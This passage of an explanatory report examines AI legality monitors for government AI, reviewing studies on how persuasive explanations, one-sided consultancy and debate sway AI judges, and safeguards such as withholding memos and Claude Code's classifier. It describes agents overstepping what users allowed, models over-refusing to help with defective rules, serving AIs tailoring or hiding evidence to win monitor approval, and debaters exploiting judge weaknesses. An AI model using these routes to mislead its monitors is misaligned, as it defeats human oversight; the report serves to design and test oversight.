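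The memos prevent 49 refusals of lawful orders but lead the monitor to approve 2.6 more unlawful ones. They therefore do more harm than good if a false approval is more than about 19 times as bad as a false refusal. Freezing an opposition party's accounts before an election could easily be that much worse than delaying a routine payment. But some refusals also do serious harm, such as one that stops the ministry from protecting two million cardholders.

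### Judges that resisted

Two of the fourteen judges did not become more willing to accept answers when given a justification. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 61.5 percent of wrong answers with no explanation, 67.7 percent with a plain justification, and 69.8 percent with empty text. It seems to become slightly stricter when any text is present, and the content of the text seems to matter little. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna increased its rejection rate for wrong answers from 28.1 to 38.5 percent and got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Part of that improvement also appeared with empty text, which is hard to explain as learning from an argument.

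Luna was less resistant on a second set of images, which showed everyday scenes. Its rejection of wrong answers fell from 75.0 to 70.8 percent with a plain justification. The rates for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 also fell, by no more than 4.2 points each, while those for the downloadable models dropped 20.3 points on average. Suttle and Lillis found a similar divide between large proprietary models and the rest when judges heard one side of a legal case. The downloadable models in the image experiment were all fairly small, so their size may explain their weakness better than their being downloadable does.

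The last two rows of the first table are controls that test whether any text at all would have the same effect. The empty text described examining the image carefully but contained nothing about the question, and made the judges slightly stricter on average. The mismatched text was reasoning about another image in the same field, and it made all fourteen judges stricter. The judges evidently read the explanations and noticed when one had nothing to do with the answer, but they were less good at noticing when a relevant explanation contradicted the picture.

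Another 70 questions were easy, and the judges answered 93.2 percent of them correctly on their own. Cai and colleagues paired each question with a deliberately wrong answer. The judges rejected 84 percent of these answers when they came with no explanation, but only 77 percent when they came with persuasive text. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller Google model, got every question right alone and still lost about six points. A judge that knows enough to answer a question therefore may not use that knowledge when it is given an answer with reasons. This weakens the hope that a monitor will be safe because it knows the law as well as the serving AI does. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Luna resisted the persuasive text on the easy questions.

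### Long reasoning from a stronger writer

Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, found a similar effect in plain text. This suggests the effect isn't specific to images, which many models interpret poorly and might rely on text to judge. They gave ten AI judges answers to factual and mathematical questions, first alone and then with the answering model's full reasoning. In one example, a model asked when Toyota first came to the United States considers 1957, the right answer, but concludes that it was 1958.

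For 500 short factual questions, the table shows the percentage of wrong answers that four of the judges each accepted. These percentages are calculated from the published rates. Qwen3-8B is a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and DeepSeek-V3.1 is a much larger Chinese model. Both appear as writers and as judges.

| Judge | Qwen3-8B's answer alone | Qwen3-8B's answer with reasoning | DeepSeek-V3.1's answer alone | DeepSeek-V3.1's answer with reasoning |
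|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 86 | 23 | 91 |
| GPT-4o | 30 | 29 | 17 | 87 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45 | 23 | 18 | 94 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 | 8 | 12 | 63 |

When the small model wrote the reasoning, the weak judge accepted far more wrong answers, while two of the three strong judges used the reasoning to find mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 8 percent of wrong answers, down from 29 percent, but it also began to reject 44 percent of the right ones. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the reasoning, every judge accepted many more wrong answers. Tu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning looks plausible and well organized even when the answer is wrong.

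These results are more worrying than those from the image questions, because reading the reasoning lowered the judges' standard for accepting an answer and also removed most of their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The published rates imply that when the judges saw DeepSeek's reasoning, discriminability fell from about 2.6 to about 0.4 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from about 2.5 to 0.7 for GPT-4o. Discriminability may have fallen less on the image questions simply because it was only about 0.5 before the judges read anything. The easy image questions can't test this explanation, because they came only with wrong answers, and measuring discriminability requires right answers too.

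The same experiment on 500 grade-school arithmetic problems gave a real example much like the thousand orders. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 478 problems correctly and 22 incorrectly. When GPT-4o could see DeepSeek's reasoning, its accuracy as a judge rose from 66.4 to 95.0 percent, but it also accepted 16 of the 22 wrong answers, up from 5.

Tu and colleagues also tested how much smooth writing affected the judges. They added four true but irrelevant sentences to the start of the reasoning, including one saying that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days. The answers stayed the same, but GPT-4o's acceptance rate dropped from 48.6 to 18.4 percent. A monitor with this weakness would be too likely to reject a clumsy memo for a lawful order and too likely to approve a fluent memo for an unlawful one.

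These judges had to give a verdict without reasoning first. Cai and colleagues likewise ran theirs at the lowest reasoning setting. A government could let its monitor reason for longer, but the evidence that this would solve the problem is rather weak. When Cai and colleagues asked six downloadable judges to reason before rating an answer, explanations still raised their ratings of wrong answers. More reasoning also helped only slightly in the one-sided legal trials.

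### When the contrary evidence is in view

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found nearly the opposite in *Beyond Accuracy*. They had five AI judges check restaurant recommendations against a user's requirements, such as low prices, good food and good service. Each wrong recommendation broke one requirement, and the judge always had a customer review that revealed the problem. The recommendation came either alone or with one of three increasingly thorough accounts of how the assistant had checked it. In the most thorough account, the assistant falsely claimed to have double-checked the requirement that the restaurant failed.

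The judges caught more than 99 percent of the wrong recommendations whichever account they read. But they rejected 39 percent of the correct recommendations when there was no account and 60 percent when the account was detailed. Most of this increase came from three downloadable models, while the two Claude Opus models changed little. (Chen and colleagues define the criterion with the opposite sign from Cai and colleagues, so in their results a lower criterion means more rejection.)

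The judges wrongly rejected some correct recommendations partly because they often couldn't tell which restaurant a review described. When Chen and colleagues labeled the reviews, the three downloadable models' false rejection rates after reading the most thorough account fell by 21 to 32 percentage points. But false rejections still rose as the accounts grew more detailed. When an account claimed a long list of checks, some judges apparently expected proof of each one and rejected the recommendation if any lacked support.

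Explanations made these judges stricter and the others more lenient, possibly for three reasons. A high price is easier to verify than a detail in a medical scan. These judges also had instructions to act as independent quality reviewers, expect mistakes and verify claims against the evidence. Finally, the accounts were mostly assertions that checks had taken place, while the image explanations contained reasons for the answer. Nobody has tested which difference matters most.

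A monitor's instructions plausibly help set its criterion, meaning how readily it gives one answer rather than another. *Represented but misread* (2026) compared language models' judgments under prompts that encouraged different answers. The criterion shifted reliably in all 14 usable comparisons, while discriminability, or how well the models told cases apart, shifted reliably in only three. The paper concludes that the criterion depends on both the model and the prompt. A government therefore can't measure a model's criterion once and assume it will stay the same after someone rewrites the monitor's instructions.

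The restaurant tasks most resemble the routine parts of legal review. If a statute requires a judge's signature and the file has none, a confident memo probably won't hide its absence. Whether a political party is a "financial entity" is a different kind of question, because no single document in the file answers it. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that their results don't cover concealed errors. Their judges always had the relevant evidence, whereas a memo that leaves out a higher court's decision withholds it.

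### Other weaknesses of AI judges

An AI judge's errors can depend on the question it is asked. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) had three AI judges rate explanations of why a system had denied a request. An explanation was valid if changing the facts it named would get the request allowed. When asked whether the reasons were correct, the judges gave 84 to 89 percent of the explanations one of the top two ratings. Those ratings would rank a valid explanation above an invalid one only 56 to 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

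The judges did better when asked whether changing those facts would get the request allowed. On that question, the strongest judge, GPT-6 Luna, ranked valid explanations above invalid ones 97 percent of the time, and the weakest did so 67 percent of the time. The first question was partly the wrong one, because an explanation can give true reasons and still be bad advice. Even so, a legality monitor might do better if asked a narrow question, such as whether the statute would still apply if the party had never moved the 40 million, than if asked whether the memo is correct.

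AI judges also respond to things unrelated to quality. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), labels giving a text's source and date changed the verdicts. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compared eight judges and found that the weakest reversed 32 percent of its verdicts when two answers swapped places. The strongest group reversed 12 to 15 percent, so the stronger judges were less biased but still affected by order. Majority votes were also less useful than they look, because the judges tended to make the same mistakes.

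### How far the results carry over to law

In the image experiment, the judge never needed the explanation because the picture alone showed whether the answer was right. A legality monitor often needs the memo, as with the company that looked like a charity but ran a prepaid card. Some of the shift toward acceptance would therefore be welcome in law, so the drop of 12 to 14 points can't be used to estimate the harm memos would do.

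Other differences suggest that law could be harder. The judges of images had the decisive evidence in front of them, while a monitor must find the relevant statutes and decisions and may depend on the ministry for the facts. Cai and colleagues tested a similar situation by giving eleven judges blank images. The judges rejected 59.9 percent of wrong answers presented without a justification, but only 37.1 percent when a plain justification came with them. They had no option to answer that they couldn't tell. A monitor can escalate, but it would have to recognize that a convincing memo doesn't replace the missing records.

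Language models may also read statutes better than scans, and a monitor would have stricter instructions than these judges had. Both differences could make legal arguments easier to judge, although Cai and colleagues found that changing the judges' instructions gave only limited and uneven protection. The mix of cases would also differ. About half the answers in the main image set were wrong, whereas a monitor might see only one unlawful order in fifty and so rarely need to refuse.

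The size of the effect in law is therefore unknown, and its direction could depend on the monitor's instructions and how easily the monitor can check the memo's claims. The experiments provide stronger evidence that a developer who tests a monitor with and without memos should report false approvals and false refusals separately, and should include enough unlawful orders to measure false approvals. With only 20 unlawful orders in the test set, a rise from two false approvals to five could easily be chance.

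## Debate experiments: does better argument help or mislead the judge?

In the image and factual-question experiments, the judge read one explanation and nobody argued against it. Other AI safety researchers have spent several years studying how adding an opponent changes the result. They worry that people will one day have to supervise AI systems with more knowledge than their supervisors. Their experiments use two set-ups that closely resemble a legality monitor's situation.

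In debate, two equally capable models argue for opposite answers to a question before a judge who knows less than they do, either a person or a weaker model. Each debater tries to win and can rebut the other. In consultancy, a single model argues for one answer, and the judge can usually question it before deciding. The researchers assign the answer, typically so that half the consultants defend a wrong one, and the judge doesn't know which ones.

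A monitor that reads only the serving AI's memo is in the position of the judge in a consultancy experiment. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) makes the same point about people who must decide whether to accept one model's answer. The finance ministry's AI argues for approval both when the minister's order is lawful and when he tells it to freeze the opposition party's accounts. It resembles a consultant assigned the right answer in the first case and the wrong answer in the second. An AI that refused to defend orders it considered unlawful would be closer to open consultancy, a variant in which the model argues only for the answer it reached itself.

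### The claim that lies are harder to defend than to refute

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes debate and claims that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. If so, the debater with the true answer has an advantage, and a judge can pick the winner without being able to work out the answer alone. Training models to win debates should then also make them more truthful.

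In the original proposal, the debaters narrow their disagreement to one small point that settles it, so the judge doesn't have to assess the whole argument. Suppose the ministry's AI argues that the emergency statute covers the party, and an opponent disagrees. They agree on what the statute says but not on what it means by "other body that holds money on behalf of others." The opponent says the ministry's reading of the phrase would cover a tennis club, and the ministry's AI denies it. The judge then only has to decide whether that reading covers a tennis club that spends its members' dues, which is much easier than deciding whether the freeze is lawful.

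This works only if the opponent can find the flaw and the judge can check the step where the argument ends. Some arguments are persuasive but too hard for the judge to evaluate, and theorists are still working on protocols for them. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, point out a further assumption, that the debater defending the wrong answer believes it is false. A debater that believes a wrong answer might defend it as well as its opponent defends the right one.

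The claim is also about refutation, and in a consultancy only the judge can refute what the AI says. Even if lies are easy to refute, a monitor that hears only from the serving AI benefits only if it looks for the refutation itself.

### Stories the judges couldn't read

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, ran the best-known comparison of the two set-ups. They used reading-comprehension questions about science fiction stories, which the debaters and consultants could read but the judges couldn't. Each question had one right answer and one tempting wrong answer. A software tool marked quotations that matched the story exactly, so the judges knew which were genuine. The models argued for three rounds, with a limit of 900 words in total.

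The table shows the percentage of questions that judges answered correctly. Guessing would give 50 percent.

| | AI judges | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 48 | 60 |
| Consultancy | 54 | 78 |
| Debate | 76 | 88 |

Khan and colleagues then made the models more persuasive. In the main version, a model wrote many arguments for each turn, sometimes sixteen or more, and another model that hadn't read the story chose the one most likely to persuade the judge. In debates, more persuasive models raised the AI judges' accuracy. Both sides argued better, but the side with the right answer improved more. In consultancies, more persuasive models lowered accuracy because the wrong consultants improved more than the right ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that models trained to be honest already argue well for right answers, so they have more room to improve when arguing for wrong ones.

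A serving AI that writes sixteen drafts and submits the most persuasive one would be doing what these consultants do. The experiment therefore supports the earlier worry that a convincing memo is weaker evidence when its writer is a better advocate. It also shows that the same skill can help a judge who hears both sides.

More capable AI judges did clearly better in debates but hardly any better in consultancies. Taking the majority verdict from several GPT-4-Turbo judgments raised accuracy by about four percentage points in debates but slightly reduced it in consultancies. Running a monitor three times on the same memo would even out its random errors, but it wouldn't supply what the memo leaves out.

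### What the wrong consultants left out

Khan and colleagues also read every transcript in which a human judge had chosen the wrong answer, which happened in 22 percent of consultancies and 12 percent of debates. In 74 percent of the failed consultancies, the judge couldn't get the key evidence from a consultant arguing for the wrong answer. The consultant quoted real passages that seemed to support its answer and avoided the ones that would have disproved it. When judges asked for contrary evidence and got none, they couldn't tell whether it didn't exist or the consultant was hiding it.

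Similarly, the 2002 interrogation memo left out *Youngstown*, and an opponent with access to a law library could have pointed out the omission in a sentence.

However, an opponent has to be good at this. In 67 percent of the failed debates, the debater with the right answer had used its evidence poorly, often by overlooking a quotation that would have settled the question. In 26 percent, it hadn't responded adequately to the other side. A debate could fail for more than one reason. Letting human judges question the debaters didn't affect accuracy, so a monitor probably can't make up for a weak opponent just by asking more questions.

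The models in this study are old, and the judges knew less than the debaters only because the researchers withheld the story from them. A legality monitor can usually read the statute and look up the cases, though it may not be able to see the ministry's files.

### People with opinions of their own

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested whether debate could help people judge claims about COVID-19, a subject on which many already had strong views. The study recruited 68 people in the United States, half with mainstream scientific views on the disease and half with skeptical ones. They judged factual claims, for example that homemade cloth masks block viruses less effectively than surgical masks. GPT-4o played the consultant and both debaters, and could cite reliable sources as well as misinformation.

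Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 percent. Consultancy barely changed it, from 61.4 to 60.0 percent, but that average combines two large and opposite effects. The figures in this table are calculated from the published results.

| Consultant's position | Judges correct before (%) | Judges correct after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 62 | 84 |
| Wrong | 61 | 37 |

Only 49.3 percent of the judges who began with the right answer kept it after hearing a consultant argue against it.

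These results also show how a government could come to prefer one-sided review. Half the consultants in this experiment were wrong, but most orders that reach a monitor will be lawful. If 98 percent are lawful and judges respond as they did here, one-sided review would get about 83 percent of decisions right, compared with 70 percent for debate. It would also approve about 63 percent of the unlawful orders, but, as in the example of the thousand orders, there are so few of these that the false approvals barely lower overall accuracy. On these figures, one-sided review has the higher overall accuracy whenever more than about 70 percent of orders are lawful. The calculation assumes that debate is equally accurate for lawful and unlawful orders and that judges don't adjust to the new mix, so the exact numbers are unreliable.

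The comparison between debate and consultancy is somewhat unfair to consultancy. The 68 participants did the consultancy sessions first. Rahman and colleagues then chose 51 of them for the debates, favoring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges therefore also had more practice. Their starting accuracy was only slightly higher, which suggests that selection doesn't explain the whole gap, though it may explain some of it.

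The AI judges in the same study didn't go through this selection, and they also did better with debate. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, was 19 percentage points more accurate with debate than with consultancy. Rahman and colleagues also tested AI judges on climate claims. Consultants arguing for the wrong answer again reduced accuracy sharply. Accuracy was steadier with debate, although GPT-4o's accuracy depended partly on whether the debater with the right answer spoke first.

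Judges with mainstream views who were wrong both before and after a session also became more confident, by about 20 points after a consultancy and 10 after a debate. Khan and colleagues found that AI judges were overconfident too, especially in consultancies. If a monitor escalates a plan to a human only when it is unsure, a persuasive memo could both mislead the monitor and remove the doubt that would have led it to escalate.

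### When nothing is hidden from the judge

Debate has a less consistent record when the judge can see all the material. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) gave AI judges 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, each with a stronger model's proposed solution. A computer could check the solutions, but the judges had to decide for themselves whether they were correct. In the open consultancy, the stronger model defended its solution. In the debate, a critic also read the solution and said whether it agreed.

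The researchers tested five pairs of stronger and weaker models. In three pairs, adding the critic reduced the judge's acceptance of wrong solutions by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, and the judge rejected correct solutions about as often as before. Debate made no clear difference in the other two pairs.

Elasky and colleagues trace the difference to two conditions. The critic had to be better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions, and the judge had to check what the critic said. Neither condition held in the two pairs where debate failed. One of those judges was gpt-oss-20B, a small OpenAI model. In reviewed cases where it reached the right verdict, it had worked through the problem itself 67 to 82 percent of the time after hearing only the proposer, but only 16 to 31 percent of the time after a critic had also spoken. It seems to have summarized the disagreement instead of investigating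 it. Adding an opponent could therefore make a weak monitor do less legal research of its own.

Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, not from later rebuttals. Replacing the critic with a second consultant didn't close the gap on the programming problems. This suggests that judges benefited from an independent check and not just from more argument. But five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, and Elasky and colleagues don't claim that their results extend to questions a computer can't check.

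*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reports tests with human and AI judges on 100 questions about little-known scientific and technical developments. Claude Opus 4.5 made all the arguments. Debate raised human accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while consultancy had no clear effect. Some of the improvement could be a return toward chance, which was 50 percent, but the debate group finished above chance.

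The AI judges often knew the answer already, and debate had mixed effects on their accuracy. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79 percent, which could be chance. Its drop after consultancy, from 84.4 to 76.6 percent, probably wasn't. Three other large models changed too little to rule out chance. Gemma-3-4B, a small open-weight model, dropped from 72.3 to 47.5 percent.

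An argument from either side can therefore mislead a monitor that already knows the law fairly well, as well as inform it. A developer would need to test the particular monitor with an opponent before assuming that an opponent would help.

The same study gives a reason to doubt that truth has the advantage. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a question after the debate, the only judge with the right answer gave it up 25.8 percent of the time, while the only judge with the wrong answer switched to the right one just 17.7 percent of the time. The pattern reversed when the panel mixed models. These differences weren't statistically reliable for panels of three, but the reversal was clear in panels of seven.

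Training is another open problem. Carro and colleagues describe other work from 2026 in which training debaters to argue before a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Adding an opponent may reduce the serving AI's incentive to exploit the monitor's weaknesses, but doesn't eliminate that incentive.

### Arguing for a position the model rejects

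An AI told to defend an order may itself consider the order unlawful. The 2025 study of belief and persuasiveness is the closest evidence on how well it would argue in that case. Most of the study's questions were moral dilemmas with no agreed right answer, so they resemble hard legal cases more than the story questions do.

The researchers asked four models each question five times and then in different words. They treated a model's usual answer as its belief and dropped any question where rewording changed a model's answer, which left 145 questions. This is a fairly thin notion of belief, as the researchers acknowledge, but it separates positions a model holds consistently from those it only argues for. For example, when keeping a promise conflicted with obeying the law, the models consistently favored the law.

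Before some of the debates and all the consultancies, a model could choose which side to defend. It first read a description of a judge who was likely to disagree with it. All four models often switched to the side they expected the judge to favor. Without the description, they rarely abandoned their own position.

A ministry's AI can't switch sides in this way, because the minister has already chosen the conclusion, but it can choose which arguments to make for it. If it knows that the monitor reads statutes literally, it may offer a literal reading even if it would normally interpret statutes by their purpose. A developer who tests a monitor only with memos written for a general reader may therefore underestimate the monitor's error rate.

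The models were also more persuasive when they defended what they believed, in both debate and consultancy. Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that lying convincingly is hard, but the judge's own leanings could also explain it. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, chose the same side of a given question in 78 to 86 percent of its rulings on average, whichever models were arguing. If it shared the debaters' beliefs, they would have won more often when defending them, even if their arguments were no better.

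If the effect is real, a monitor would have some protection against a serving AI that knows an order is unlawful and defends it anyway. It would have less protection against one that has sincerely misread the law, perhaps because its training rewarded it for winning approval. That AI would believe its own defense, so its memo would benefit from sincerity.

The ratings of individual arguments showed the opposite. GPT-5-chat compared arguments that a single model had written for and against that model's own belief, without knowing which was which. It usually rated the arguments against the belief as clearer and more relevant, and they tended to contain more evidence and examples. The study's speculative explanation, which it doesn't test, is that defending a rejected position takes more elaborate work, as lying does for people.

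A monitor that graded memos on clarity and supporting detail might therefore give a high score to a memo for an order that the serving AI considers unlawful. The evidence comes from a single AI rater, and the law graduates in Suttle and Lillis's trials showed how unreliable such ratings can be. Still, the result is a reason not to use a quality score instead of deciding whether the order is lawful.

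When the debaters took turns, the judge also favored the second speaker in nearly every match-up. In a two-sided review, a serving AI that always had the last word could gain an advantage unrelated to the law.

### Which legal questions give the judge something to check

Khan and colleagues used only questions that every reader with enough time had answered correctly and found unambiguous, which makes them close to the opposite of hard legal cases. They also limit their conclusions to settings where debaters can show the judge verified evidence. They warn that without such evidence, a debater could invent a version of events in which its answer is right.

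Much of the law meets this condition. Statutes and most court decisions are public texts, and software can check a quotation against them. If the minister's memo cites a decision that doesn't exist or misquotes one that does, an opponent can point this out and the monitor can confirm it in seconds. A capable monitor might catch such errors without an opponent.

Debate should help more with omissions, such as the higher court's decision missing from the account-freezing memo. A monitor working alone has to think to look for such a decision. If an opponent names it, the monitor only has to read it and check that it is still good law. In Khan and colleagues' study, consultants arguing for the wrong answer withheld this kind of evidence from judges. The experiments give the strongest reason for adding an opponent in cases like this.

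An opponent can also help the judge with disputed facts, provided that it can see the records. Both debaters in the story experiment had read the whole story. An opponent without access to the central bank's data could question the claim that the party moved 40 million in a week, but it couldn't show that the claim was false. In national security cases, where the government often keeps the facts secret, an opponent that had read only the ministry's memo would add much less.

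An opponent can also test a reading of the statute with examples such as the tennis club, much as the critics in the programming experiment looked for inputs that broke a solution. But the tennis club example doesn't prove the ministry's reading wrong in the way a wrong output proves a program wrong, because the statute may really be as broad as its words. The example shows a drawback of that reading, and the monitor still has to judge how much the drawback should count.

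In the story experiment, the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations in 26 percent of failed debates, compared with 5 percent of failed consultancies. It required large inferences beyond the text in 14 percent of failed debates and 4 percent of failed consultancies. Debate had removed many of the errors caused by hidden evidence, so a larger share of the remaining errors involved questions that depended on inference or were hard to settle with quotations.

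Many hard cases are of this kind. Both sides may quote genuine decisions correctly and still disagree about which matters more, or whether a threat to the payment system is "serious" enough to justify a freeze. In the two-sided trials on divided appeals, stronger advocates won more often whichever party they represented. A debate on such questions can show the monitor what the sides disagree about, but a win for the side defending the order is weak evidence that the order is lawful.

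## Which safeguards the evidence supports

Most of the evidence on safeguards comes from AI systems that review something other than the legality of orders, such as computer commands or answers about pictures. This evidence supports some proposals much better than others. Many measures that would stop more unlawful orders would also stop more lawful ones.

### Withholding the memo

An agent's memo can't persuade a monitor that never reads it. Anthropic uses this safeguard in the auto mode of Claude Code, its AI agent for programmers, where a second AI model, the classifier, decides whether the agent may carry out each risky action. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but none of the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't talk it into a bad decision.

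Anthropic also tried a version that could read the agent's explanations and the results of its earlier actions. It did worse on real cases in which agents had gone beyond what the user wanted. This is fairly direct evidence for withholding the memo, but Anthropic added both kinds of material at once, so the explanations may not account for the whole drop. Another version, which was not given even the user's messages, let the fewest dangerous actions through but blocked things users had plainly asked for.

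A legality monitor would lose more than Anthropic's classifier does by not reading the agent's memo. Anthropic accepts that its classifier sometimes can't tell whether the agent looked up a job number or made it up. The ministry's monitor could miss a fact that decides the case, such as the fact that the company that looks like a charity runs a prepaid card for two million people.

Lawyers would also object that a decision-maker should hear those affected before ruling. Under that principle, the ministry has some claim to submit its memo, but the opposition party has a stronger claim to be heard because the ministry wants to freeze the party's money. A monitor that reads only the ministry's memo already breaks the principle.

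One compromise is to let the serving AI supply facts without argument. It would fill in a form naming the statute, the facts that trigger it, the records that prove them and any exception it relies on. The monitor would then decide for itself whether the statute applies.

This would still leave a serious weakness. Anthropic's classifier missed 17 percent of 52 real actions that went too far. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the shared code's history. The argument in the account-freezing memo also depends on reading a permission too broadly, and the classifier made that mistake without being given such an argument.

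### Ruling before reading

The monitor could instead rule on the order using only the statute and the form, and record that ruling before reading the memo. It would then read the memo and rule again. If it changed its decision, it would have to name the fact or authority that made the difference.

Cai and colleagues tested a rough version of this in their image experiment. They gave ten of the judges one of five short instructions for rating answers that came with persuasive text. The table gives the averages.

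| What the judge received | Wrong answers rejected (%) | Right answers rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 40.2 | 22.5 |
| Answer with persuasive text | 24.4 | 11.3 |
| The same, told to be conservative about accepting | 30.4 | 14.3 |
| The same, told to work out its own answer first | 27.5 | 13.3 |
| The same, warned that the explanation may bias it | 25.3 | 11.7 |
| The same, warned that the explanation may be persuasive | 25.2 | 11.2 |
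| The same, told to summarize the explanation first | 24.2 | 11.8 |

Compared with persuasive text alone, judges rejected 25 percent more wrong answers when given the conservative instruction and 13 percent more when told to answer first. Answering first restored only about a fifth of the rejections that the text had prevented. The two warnings hardly helped. Asking for a summary made no difference on average, but it nearly doubled one judge's rejection rate for wrong answers, from 15.7 to 31.1 percent, and cut another's from 25.8 to 15.8 percent.

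This was a weak test of the safeguard because the judges could already see the persuasive text when they were supposed to work out their own answers. If a monitor ruled before receiving the memo, at least its first decision would be free of the memo's influence.

A monitor that rules before reading the agent's memo might still be persuaded by it afterwards. In the legal trials, the Claude models changed their rulings more often when they could see the earlier one, while GPT-5.1 changed its rulings slightly less often. The first ruling may be most useful as a record, because it identifies the approvals that depended on the memo, which a human should check first.

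A model can write a plausible explanation for almost any change of decision. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's legal expert found nothing unsound in the answers of models that had reached opposite conclusions. The requirement to explain a change would work better if only a new fact or legal authority could justify one, such as proof that the company has two million cardholders. If the monitor merely prefers a different reading of the same phrase, the case should go to a human. Ruling twice adds little expense, but the extra escalations might add a lot.

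### A stricter standard for approval

The conservative instruction affected judges very differently. With it, Gemma 3-12B, a small Google model, rejected 22.7 percentage points more of the wrong answers, while InternVL3.5-8B, another small downloadable model, rejected 1 point fewer. Gemma also rejected 24.8 percent of the right answers, up from 9.8 percent.

The conservative instruction helps only up to a point, because it made the judges harder to satisfy but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Discriminability, calculated from the averages in the table, stays close to 0.5 whether or not the judges see persuasive text or receive the instruction. The acceptance criterion, which is lower when judges accept more readily, falls from −0.50 to −0.95 when the text is present and rises to −0.79 with the instruction. The ten judges didn't include Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.6 Luna, which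 had resisted explanations best, so the results may not apply to the strongest models.

A government could require more certainty for actions with higher stakes. Kolt and colleagues treat the level of assurance as a design decision, which might be expressed as a minimum probability that an action is lawful. The monitor could then approve a routine payment that is probably lawful, but approve freezing a party's accounts only when the statute clearly applies. This minimum would offer little assurance if the monitor were as overconfident as some of the AI judges in the debate experiments.

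Claude Code's two-stage classifier gives an idea of the trade-off between allowing overreaching actions and blocking ordinary ones. The first stage, a fast filter designed to err on the side of blocking, allowed 6.6 percent of overreaching actions and blocked 8.5 percent of ordinary ones. When a slower second stage rechecked everything the filter had flagged, the share of ordinary actions blocked fell to 0.4 percent, but the share of overreaching actions allowed rose to 17 percent.

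Suppose the same rates applied to 1,000 orders, 20 of them unlawful. The strict filter would approve about 1.3 unlawful orders and refuse 83 lawful ones. The two stages together would approve 3.4 unlawful orders and refuse 4 lawful ones. At these rates, the strict filter is the better choice only if a false approval is at least 38 times as bad as a false refusal. A false approval could easily be that bad if the order freezes an opposition party's accounts, but this is unlikely for most of what a ministry does.

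### What false refusals cost

People often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they approve of, such as traffic laws. O'Keefe and colleagues raise this as a problem for AI that follows the law automatically. They cite work on what would happen if European data protection law moved from selective enforcement to constant automated monitoring. Rules that regulators rarely enforce would start to have practical effects, even where legislators never meant them to apply so aggressively. They conclude that AI agents probably shouldn't obey every law perfectly.

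A legality monitor could cause similar trouble inside a government. Suppose a benefits clerk accepts a form two days late from a woman who has just left hospital, although the rule has no exception for illness. A monitor that checked every action against the rule would stop him, though few people would want that.

This objection is much weaker for the laws that are most important here. Hardly anyone wants a government to enforce the ban on torture selectively against itself. The monitor could block violations of core constitutional and criminal law and only record minor irregularities. *Law-Following AI* proposes a similar priority.

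Present models may not make that distinction well. For *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) used an AI model to help write 1,290 requests in which a user asks how to get around a rule. In most of them, the rule was obviously defective. For example, an illegitimate authority had imposed it, it was applied retroactively, or the user had a compelling reason for an exception. Eighteen model set-ups failed to help with 75.4 percent of these requests. Even among requests that needed no independently dangerous knowledge, the figure was 59.6 percent.

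The models often discussed what was wrong with the rule and then declined to help. The AI grader found that they engaged with the defect in 57.5 percent of cases, though human reviewers found that it gave too much credit for engagement. More lenient models weren't necessarily more discerning. Grok-4 helped with 58 percent of the requests about defective rules, but also with 33.5 percent of those about good ones.

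The requests in the study came from users who wanted help breaking rules, whereas a legality monitor reviews a government's orders. A monitor should also uphold some unjust laws, because its job is to judge lawfulness. But some of the defects in the study's rules are legal as well as moral. A monitor that treated every rule as valid would reject an official's correct refusal to apply a retroactive penalty. It would also approve a freeze under an emergency decree that the government had no power to issue, so excessive deference to rules can cause false approvals as well as false refusals.

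### Checking facts and authorities at the source

A monitor could check the memo's claims itself, using central bank records and official legal databases, and search for rulings that the memo leaves out.

This proposal has some of the best support, because it gives the monitor information that helps it tell lawful orders from unlawful ones. The AI judges in the restaurant experiment caught more than 99 percent of wrong recommendations when they had the customer review that revealed the problem. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how testers from Apollo Research, an AI safety company, looked for dangerous actions that Claude Code's classifier would miss. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more facts about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public or private. On new test cases that Anthropic had not seen, the classifier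 then caught about half of the actions it had previously missed, but missed about 2 percent of those it had previously caught.

Checking is easier if the memo takes the form of an argument graph. O'Keefe and colleagues note that authors can attach a source of law or a reason to every step. The minister's memo would look roughly like this:

1. The statute allows the minister to freeze the accounts of a "financial entity." Source: the statute.
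2. The party collects dues and spends them on its members' behalf. Source: the party's accounts.
3. Collecting and spending dues makes the party a body that "holds money on behalf of others." Source: none.
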